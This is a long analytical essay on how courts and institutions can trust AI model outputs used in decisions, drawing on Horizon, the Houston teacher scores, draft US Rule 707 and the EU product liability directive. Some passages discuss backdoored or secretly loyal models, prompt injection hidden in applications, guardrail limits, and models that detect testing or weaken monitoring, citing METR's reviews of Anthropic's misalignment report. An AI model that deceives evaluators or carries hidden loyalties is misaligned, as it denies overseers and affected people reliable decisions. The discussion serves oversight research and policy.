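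Each operator saw only one branch, and many later recalled the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office could compare complaints from the whole country. In July 2013 a barrister advised it that the Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this on to people already convicted, and the advice surfaced only during the appeals seven years later.

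Horizon is therefore strong evidence of how badly a presumption can work when one side holds all the records, but it does not show that the repeal of section 69 caused the convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the journalist Nick Wallis's site Post Office Scandal, notes that nobody appears to have quoted the presumption in any branch operator's case. Section 69 might not have saved the operators anyway, because a requirement of proof does little good if a signed statement from the supplier satisfies it. For years after the repeal, Fujitsu employees signed witness statements that copied the section's wording almost exactly, affirming that the system had been operating properly at all material times.

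An applicant to the grants agency would be worse off than Misra in one respect, because the applicant sees only a rejection, which looks the same whether or not the model worked. A branch operator at least knew that money was missing and could count the cash.

### What has followed in England

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. Its proposal covered material generated by software, including AI output, but excluded breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025.

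In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be an enormous obstacle for defendants, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). But criminal courts receive text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency every day, and Levitt warned that requiring proof of each one could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for a narrower rule covering convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output.

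The members proposed a softer version in March. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. They withdrew it on 10 March after talks with Levitt, leaving the presumption in place. According to Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the branch operators, Levitt intended to use the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation.

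Arbuthnot also gave the best available answer to the fear of a standstill. In a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he read out comparisons that Levitt had sent him. France requires the party offering digital evidence to show that it is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process. Criminal courts in all three countries still function. But a one-line summary in a minister's letter is not enough to establish how strictly judges apply these rules, and *Shephard* shows that a strict rule can be easy to satisfy.

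The Post Office has also been defending convictions based on Capture, an earlier accounting program that it distributed on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the same debate that when campaigners first raised the matter, the Post Office said it had no information about the program. It nevertheless opposed the first appeal, and in June 2026 it was still in dispute with critics over its objections, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

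### Machine output in American courts

The Federal Rules of Evidence set a low bar for admitting computer output, although the United States has no general presumption that computers work. Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) gives the example of describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person, who could be the vendor's own engineer, do this in a written certificate, so no witness has to appear unless the other side raises a genuine dispute.

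These rules concern authenticity, or whether an item is what the party offering it claims it is. A printout can be the authentic output of a bad model. Critics of Rule 901(b)(9) argue that its wording confuses authenticity with the soundness of the model. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, addresses this complaint.

Courts normally assess reliability under Rule 702, which requires an expert witness's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If a human expert uses an AI model, the judge can examine that use under the rule. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explained that it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when a technician with no expertise runs the model and presents its answer in court. The committee proposed Rule 707 to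 close this gap by holding the model's answer to the same standard as an expert's opinion.

The federal rules committee published a first version of the rule in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026) objected that the term "machine-generated" would cover far more than machine learning. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Civil liberties groups replied that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

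In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output. It requires advance notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee decided not to put the redraft out for public comment and planned to consult technical experts first. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft, and it would need another round of public comment, then approval by the Supreme Court and time for Congress to object, before it could take effect.

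None of these American or English rules requires a court to establish separately that nobody had altered the model, though the question could arise indirectly under some of them.

| Rule | What the party relying on the output must show | When a change to the model would matter |
|---|---|---|
| English presumption | Nothing, until someone shows that the computer may have been faulty | If the other side finds a sign of it |
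| Section 69 (repealed) | The computer was working properly, or any fault did not affect the document | If it made the document inaccurate |
| Rules 901(b)(9) and 902(13) | The process produces an accurate result, to a low standard | If it casts doubt on accuracy |
| Draft Rule 707 | The output is more likely than not reliable | If the tests were on a different version, or the records are too poor to audit |

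Under the committee's explanatory note to draft Rule 707, judges would consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. A party that had tested one snapshot of a model and used another would have to explain why the test results apply to the one it used.

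The grants agency might never face any of this, because the federal rules of evidence govern trials and most agency proceedings do not have to follow them. A court reviewing the agency's decision would normally look at the agency's record and apply the presumption of regularity in the agency's favour.

### A presumption that gives way sooner

Defenders of the presumption can argue that the Post Office broke the rules they favour, because it withheld evidence of faults that it had a duty to disclose. They can propose keeping the presumption, but shifting the burden of proof once a challenger shows modest grounds for doubt, and making the institution hand over the records the challenger needs.

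The American committee has drafted a procedure like this for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. Under its working draft of Rule 901(c), a party that wants an inquiry must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone used AI to fabricate a recording. The other side must then show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. A 2024 version, which *You can't cross-examine a machine* criticised in the Daily Journal, would have made the challenger prove that the item was probably fabricated or altered. Both drafts concern a particular item of evidence, such as a video, and neither would apply to a genuine score from a corrupted model, though courts or agencies could borrow the two steps.

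For the grants agency, a modest showing might be a notice from the provider that its service was faulty during the week in question, two nearly identical applications with very different scores, or evidence that the vendor used a model alias that switched to a different version halfway through the round. Few of the 12,000 applicants could produce such evidence, so the agency could continue its ordinary work. If one did, the agency would have to show that the model was working when it scored that application.

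This would probably have helped in the Horizon cases. An unexplained shortfall and a record of calls to the helpline would have obliged the Post Office to disclose the error log and the complaints from other branches. But some disclosure has to come before any showing of doubt. English law already shifts the burden when a party shows that the software may have been faulty, and branch operators could not show this because the Post Office withheld the evidence of faults. Baroness Kidron asked the minister in March 2026 how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. An agency could routinely give every rejected applicant the version identifier and a list of known incidents, at little cost per case.

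How much an institution must show could also depend on the stakes. A spelling checker might keep the full presumption of soundness, while a model that decides who loses a benefit might get much less of it. A 2024 European directive on product liability goes further in one respect, presuming a defect when a defendant withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose.

This version of the view is much better than the one the Post Office practised, but it works best against faults with visible symptoms, such as the shortfalls Horizon's bugs produced. A backdoor might have no noticeable symptoms, so an applicant harmed by one may never find even modest grounds for doubt.

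It also depends on records. A court can order the grants agency to disclose everything it has about the model, but that may be only a list of scores and a trade name. If the agency must then prove that the model was working properly on the day of the decision, it will probably fail, even if nothing was wrong.

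## The view that an institution without proof of integrity may not rely on the model

Holders of a third view say an institution may not rely on a model's output unless it can show that it used the model it had approved, with no unauthorised changes. A decision that depended on the output would be invalid, and the institution would have to decide again without the model. Someone whose grant application had been rejected would get a fresh decision but would not automatically get the grant.

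The best argument for this view is that the institution could have prevented the problem. The grants agency decided to use a model, chose the vendor and signed the contract. It could have required a pinned snapshot and a version identifier with every score, and it could have saved whatever the vendor's software sent back. Even if each exchange ran to 100,000 characters, the text for all 12,000 applications would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The applicant could do none of this, and may not have known that the agency used a model.

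Counting missing proof against the agency would lead it to ask for proof before signing a contract with a vendor. If missing proof counts against the applicant instead, the agency does better by keeping fewer records, and the vendor has little reason to offer them. The rule would also help people who, like the branch operators in the Horizon cases, cannot get evidence of a fault.

### The Houston teachers

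An American court came close to this view in a case about a scoring system much simpler than a language model. From 2011 the public school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers partly on their pupils' test results. It bought the scores from the software company SAS. The company's system, EVAAS, compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error (a measure of how much chance might have affected it) and sorted teachers into five bands. A score of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest band and −1.99 in the band above, though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between the two.

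Teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract in 2012. The district also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

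Teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores, and the teachers' expert could not either, despite having far more access to the code. Even if someone had found a mistake, the district would not have corrected it promptly. It told teachers that it would have to pay for the whole analysis again, and that a new run might change everyone else's results.

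In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the teachers' union and nine teachers sued under the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property, including a job under contract. On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith refused to rule for the district on that claim without a trial. He followed *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned their dismissals because the urine samples had been destroyed and the controllers could not arrange their own tests. Smith held that the Houston teachers were likewise entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

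The district objected that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith accepted this, but held that the district still could not violate its employees' rights. When a public body bases high-stakes decisions on an algorithm too secret to allow due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". On that reasoning, the grants agency could not use a confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract as an excuse.

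*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district settled before trial in October 2017, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing not to dismiss teachers on "unverifiable" scores. The settlement still allowed scores that a teacher could independently test. But Zeph Capo, the Houston union's president, said in AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

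The ruling only partly supports this view. Smith required the district to give teachers a chance to check their scores. He did not require it to prove that SAS's software was sound, and he did not find that any score was wrong. With a language model, the difference between allowing a check and proving soundness may disappear, because an applicant cannot rerun a snapshot once the provider has retired it, just as the controllers could not retest their samples.

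The teachers also had contracts to protect. A Tennessee court held in 2016 that teachers had no comparable right to a bonus, and a first-time applicant probably has no right to a grant either. Someone would have a stronger case if an agency had cut off a benefit they already received. A customer turned down by a private bank could not use this argument, because the constitutional duty binds only public bodies.

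### Inferring the worst from missing records

Under a much older practice, courts can infer that evidence one side has lost or destroyed would have hurt that side's case, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to value them as if they were of the finest quality.

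Someone who destroys a record on purpose probably expected it to hurt them, so the destruction is some evidence against them. Losing a record through carelessness isn't, because the record might have helped them. Drawing the same inference against a careless party makes sense mainly as a way to make people keep records and bear the consequences of the uncertainty they cause. The view about AI models depends mostly on this reason, since many institutions that lack proof will have hidden nothing.

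American federal courts no longer accept carelessness as enough for an adverse inference about electronic records. Before 2015 many of them imposed severe penalties for negligence, according to the National Law Review. Since December 2015 they have applied a new version of Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose terms appear in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*. It works in stages:

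1. The court decides whether a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit that it expected or was already fighting, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether anything can replace what it lost.
2. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
3. Only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information may the court presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party.

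The change was partly a response to the "excessive effort" that litigants had put into preserving records. They had done so because courts in different parts of the country applied different standards, according to the drafters' note quoted in *Failure to Take Reasonable Steps to Preserve Electronically Stored Information*.

Rule 37(e) would do little for the rejected grant applicant. The agency let the full outputs be deleted months before anyone complained, when it probably did not expect a lawsuit, and it could not have lost the version identifiers because it never collected them. Once the applicant threatens to sue, the agency has to save what remains, which may mean telling the vendor to stop its routine deletions.

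A separate legal duty to keep records would help the applicant more. Another *Judicature* article, *Rule 37(e)*, explains that if a party knew of such a duty and usually complied with it, a court may infer from a lapse that the party acted intentionally. A statute requiring agencies to record which model they used would therefore make it much harder for them to excuse gaps in their records.

### The European directive on defective products

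European lawmakers have shifted some of the burden of missing evidence through product law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products without proving that anyone was at fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers use it over the internet. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law, and Germany's version takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

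A claimant must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The directive makes this easier:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect any trade secrets.
3. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
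4. If the maker complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove, perhaps because of its technical complexity, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can try to rebut either presumption.

This is milder than the view that an institution without proof must lose. The claimant must first present a plausible case, and the European Union explains in the directive's introductory notes that it wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Makers have to disclose only evidence at their disposal, so a maker that never kept logs may have little to disclose. Part of this problem is addressed in the notes, which extend the presumption of a defect to products that lack legally required logging. The EU's AI Act requires some logging.

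The rules on updates are useful when nobody knows which version of a model ran. A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from software within the maker's control, including updates, and a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply them. So if a provider runs a model on its own servers, its liability may be much the same whether the defect was in the first snapshot or a later one.

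Tampering by an outsider is not a complete excuse. Weak security can make a product defective, and a maker's liability for a defect is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. Only individuals can receive compensation. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves. A patient who received the wrong dose because of an error in an AI transcript might have a claim against the software's maker, but someone who lost a grant, a loan or a job interview would have none under the directive.

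The directive also does not govern public decisions as such. It gives courts no power to set aside a refusal, and the defendant is normally the product's maker or importer, not the institution that used it. An institution that builds a model for its own use can count as a maker, but it would still be liable only for the listed harms.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

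### Problems with a strict rule

A strict rule could reward institutions that leave no trace of using a model. An agency can lose for lack of proof only if someone knows that a model was involved, and the first record the government produced in the humanities grants case did not mention ChatGPT. An official who privately pastes applications into a chatbot, or who rejects them on a hunch, leaves no model log for a court to examine, while an agency that openly logs its model could lose because one day of logs is missing. Supporters of the rule can answer that agencies should have to declare every use of a model and give reasons for every decision. That would help, but it is hard to enforce against officials who keep no records.

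The rule would also be stricter for models than for people, since the agency does not have to prove that nobody bribed its human reviewers. The difference is partly justified, because a bribed reviewer might see a few dozen applications, while an altered model could score all 12,000. Still, a model with patchy records may be more accurate than the tired reviewers who would replace it. In a hospital, refusing to use a good diagnostic model until its records were complete could lead to deaths.

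Large vendors could probably supply the proof most easily, because they can spread the cost of security and outside audits over more customers. A small vendor that resells another company's model may be unable to get the provider's records at any price. If only a few vendors qualified, more institutions would depend on the same models, and an attacker who altered one of them would affect more people. An agency could reduce this dependence by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would need staff who can run it securely.

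Many gaps will also be harmless. Suppose the vendor lost its version records for one day of the eight months. The agency handles about 50 applications a day, and a strict rule would void all of that day's decisions that depended on the score, even if the same snapshot ran the day before and the day after. If the agency ranks applications against each other for a fixed budget, rescoring those 50 could also push others across the cut-off, much as correcting one teacher's score in Houston could have changed everyone else's.

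### A duty that depends on the stakes

Supporters of this view can reply that the duty should grow with the stakes, and the law offers some precedents. When American courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone, they consider the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, as Smith noted in the Houston case. When electronic records are lost, courts appear to be choosing proportionate, "middle ground" measures if the loss harmed one side but the other had no bad intent, according to Mondaq's *Electronic Discovery Information Governance Tip of the Month*.

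*AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, takes a similar approach to record-keeping. It recognises that suitable records vary with the type of system, and recommends keeping them while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. In comments to the agency, a law firm suggested three more years, and a group of music organisations suggested at least seven.

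The duty might be scaled like this:

| Use of the model | What the institution must be able to show | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the spelling in letters | Nothing about the model | The decision stands |
| Scoring applications that staff also read in full | Which version ran, and that staff formed their own view | Staff reread the close cases without the scores |
| Rejecting applications below a cut-off | Which version scored each application, and that it was the approved one | Anyone rejected can have a fresh decision without the score |
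| Stopping a benefit or dismissing an employee | The same, with evidence that the affected person can check | The institution may not rely on the output |

Institutions would be tempted to understate the stakes. Houston's school district argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith did not believe an officer could freely ignore it, given the district's goal of removing most of the teachers with low scores. A vague scale would also leave institutions guessing how much to keep, so someone else should set the levels in advance. Even then, the scale could miss a model that tilted thousands of minor decisions slightly in one company's favour.

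Under the strict version, the grants agency would have to set aside every rejection that depended on the score, because it has only the scores and the model's trade name. If there were 10,000 of them and each took an hour to reconsider, the work would occupy about six people for a year. The awards would also be in doubt, since they depended on the same scores.

Under the scaled version, the agency would tell rejected applicants that it could not identify the model and offer each a new decision. If one in ten accepted, one person could do the work in about seven months. For the vendor's single missing day, evidence that the same snapshot ran before and after that day might be enough. Before the next round, the agency would have to get the vendor's contract to require version records. If the vendor refused, the agency would have to stop using the score as a cut-off, as the remedy in Houston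 implies.

Better records would not settle every complaint. In Houston, Smith separated the question of whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from whether the score measured good teaching. The teachers lost their claim that it was irrational to judge them by the scores, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The grants agency might one day satisfy even the strict version of the view by proving that it ran the approved snapshot, unaltered, on every application, but the snapshot might still be bad at judging applications.

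## The view that independent testing and monitoring matter more than proof of origin

People who hold a fourth view think institutions should worry less about where a model came from and more about how it behaves. They want someone with no stake in the result to test the model and keep testing it for as long as the institution uses it. A provider could keep a signed record of every step in a model's training and still sell a model that marks down applicants who write in a second language, while a model with large gaps in its history might score applications well.

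A behavioural test can reveal a fault, such as misreading budgets, whether an attacker, a careless engineer or the training data caused it. Ordinary mistakes probably harm many more applicants than sabotage does, and even a perfect record of the model's origin would reveal few of those mistakes.

Models also change too often for a single certificate to mean much. A certificate issued for OpenAI's chat-latest in May 2026 would have been out of date by the end of June. Providers can miss problems in their own safeguards too. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, thinks assessing a company periodically is much more promising, at least for some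 risks, than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

### The NIST proof

On 9 June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails (the rules and filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests) can withstand every attack. NIST said the proof supports continuous monitoring and that organisations should give up "one and done" security.

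The proof is by a NIST scientist, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The operator has a policy that blocks some prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence about the weather. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. Vassilev's main theorem holds that for any checker, there is a true statement about the blocked prompts that it can never verify. The argument adapts one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

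1. Pick a large number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through every blocked prompt and every possible proof. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and outputs that prompt.
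4. This program is short. The number *n* appears in it once and takes up only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. The rest of the program does not grow with *n*.
5. If the program ever stopped, a short program would have output a prompt that only long programs can output. That is impossible, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

Vassilev then extends the theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length, by assuming that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. The extension is weaker than it looks because, in one of its two cases, the chosen statement is false, so a checker that rejects it is working correctly.

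The theorem does not establish Vassilev's conclusion, which NIST repeats, that some prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker cannot verify concerns how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, the theorem would apply even to a filter that blocked everything, though no prompt would get through.

*No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more careful result about filters on a model's output. It assumes that the model can produce any finite string of text. A filter can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For example, an algorithm can easily check a rule that answers must be "yes" or "no". If no algorithm can decide this for a policy, a filter that blocks every forbidden output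 must also block infinitely many permitted ones. According to the paper, this does not show how often filters fail in practice, or that they are ineffective.

NIST's practical advice has better support from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks through prompts almost always succeeded against AI agents. NIST recommends having teams search constantly for new attacks, making regular updates to block the ones they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack works. The aim is to make attacks not worth attempting.

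The grants agency has reason to follow NIST's advice, since applicants write the text that the model reads, and one of them could hide an instruction in it. But NIST's proof concerns hostile prompts and does not address biased scoring, a silent change of snapshot or a backdoor in the weights. The case for monitoring those rests on incidents like the ones in which Anthropic and OpenAI served faulty models. Following NIST's advice would also make the configuration harder to track, because every filter update changes it. The agency would need to record those updates to know which filters an applicant's score had passed through.

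### Who can be trusted to test

Nearly everyone in a position to test the agency's model would prefer certain results. The vendor wants to keep the contract, and the agency would rather not reopen 12,000 decisions.

Outside assessors help only if they can report bad results without losing business. The US government relies on "independent" assessors to check the security claims of companies that sell it cloud computing. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a ProPublica article (Dudley, 2026), reports that the companies pay these assessors. The small federal office meant to ensure the services were secure was also an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Assessors whose income depends on the companies they evaluate have a reason to be lenient. One remedy would be for the companies to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the assessors.

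But public bodies have their own interests. In its commentary on secret loyalties, the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the government bodies equipped to evaluate the most advanced models all belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president or a senior official.

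The executive also has considerable power over the companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for AI chips, other departments enforce competition law, and security approvals determine which products agencies may buy. The foundation argues that nobody in government would have to ask for a loyal model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. Officials with enough access to check a model for hidden loyalties could also use that access to shape it.

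The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, or a new body with similar protection. It would have legal authority to test the models that government uses, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, the foundation says, nonprofits should start testing commercial models. Companies might welcome this, because if they were pressed to plant a loyalty in a model, they could truthfully reply that outsiders would find it.

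That reply assumes that the outsiders' tests would work, which is doubtful when they can only send a model questions. The proposal also shifts the conflict of interest rather than removing it, because a body that answers to Congress might be slow to check whether a model favours the majority party. Even so, two evaluators overseen by different bodies would be harder to capture than one. A larger problem is that a federal evaluator might test the model underneath a vendor's product but would probably never see the instructions the vendor had added for scoring grants.

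### The secret federal framework

In 2026, the US government began reviewing some advanced models before their release, but it has not told the public what it looks for. An executive order of 2 June set up the process. According to a court declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, a classified set of tests identifies which models federal agencies should review. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only companies taking part would see the details.

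Three days later Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text of the framework, its legal basis, and the names of the participants. On 1 September it sued them under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it told the court that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review. The White House calls the framework voluntary, but Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive is in effect choosing which companies may release their products, without legal authority.

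More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first responded to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records that revealed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that came with the reply. One record is the seven-page framework. Another is a draft of the executive order,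 which the government says covers the legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

The government says publishing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says that the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists, and that the draft order is protected as legal advice and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

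Some secrecy makes a test better, because a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. Examiners keep exam papers secret for the same reason, but they publish the syllabus and the grades. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar comparison with banks, whose outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. If the grants agency's vendor announced that its model had been through the federal review, the agency could not tell whether the review had looked for secret loyalties or only for help with cyberattacks, so it could not use the result to defend any rejection.

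### What METR learned from the unpublished report

Letting a reviewer read confidential material and publish a judgement on it is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages removed, is partly about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. It supports this conclusion partly by claiming that there was little risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment, which would presumably include a secret loyalty.

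METR staff read the internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

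Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring and had no way to know it. The same could be true of any summary of test results a vendor sends the grants agency.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only the report and did not check the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it but did neither, and they changed only minor points after its comments. METR had more access for its next review, which covered a section about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removal and say whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again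 agreed that the risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has promised METR the kind of lasting access an employee has, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such arrangements to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

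These are serious objections, although METR has criticised its host before. In an earlier review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. However, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors after an unfavourable report, and METR has no such protection.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so auditors must rely on judgement rather than an agreed standard. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that others can argue about it. The grants agency's problem is easier to measure, because a tester can count misread budgets or check whether the same application gets a lower score under a foreign name, then publish both the method and the result.

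### Testing the service that made the decisions

All of this testing may be of no use to a rejected applicant if the tester examined one snapshot and the vendor ran another.

Supporters of this view can answer that the tester should examine the live service. Each day, an outside tester could mix five invented applications in with the 50 or so that the agency handles. These would look like the real ones and go through the same account, filters and servers, but their correct treatment would already be known. If a fault like Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of requests, the chance that it would affect at least one of the 150 invented applications submitted over a month is 1 − 0.992¹⁵⁰, or about 70%. Noticing the fault would be harder, because a misrouted application might still get a normal score.

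A change of snapshot should be easier to notice, because it affects every request. The tester could submit the same 200 old applications every week, and twice on the first day to see how much scores vary by chance. If 4% of the applications cross the cut-off between the first day's two runs, but 15% cross it from one week to the next, something has probably changed.

The grants agency did none of this, but it could still test the decisions, because it has the applications and the scores. Outside readers could assess 400 randomly chosen applications, two readers to each, without seeing the scores. If the model's scores differed from the readers' assessments much more often than those assessments differed from each other, the agency would know that the scoring had gone wrong, whichever version of the model produced the scores. This would cost a small fraction of what reconsidering every rejection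 would.

The test would be much worse at finding a targeted attack. If someone had altered the model to favour 12 of the 12,000 applications, a random sample of 400 would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. Invented applications would also miss the attack unless one happened to contain its trigger. Some models may also detect that they are being tested, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report.

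Even a good result would apply only to the round as a whole. If the tester found that the model was right 97% of the time, the applicant still would not know whether theirs was one of the other 3%, or whether the vendor had switched models on the day it scored them. To apply the result to one rejection, the agency would need a record linking that score to the version the tester examined, so supporters of testing still need this record even if they can do without much of the model's history.

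## Can an institution prove which model produced an output?

The easiest way to link a score to a model version is to store the model name returned with each answer. If the vendor has pinned a snapshot, the name identifies one set of weights. But the name is just text that the provider's server writes and the vendor's software passes on, so either company could supply a wrong name, by mistake or on purpose.

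The provider's internal logs are better evidence, because the company also uses them to bill customers and trace faults, and a false entry might clash with other records. But they are still records that a company keeps about itself, and in an ordinary database an administrator can often change an old entry without leaving an obvious trace.

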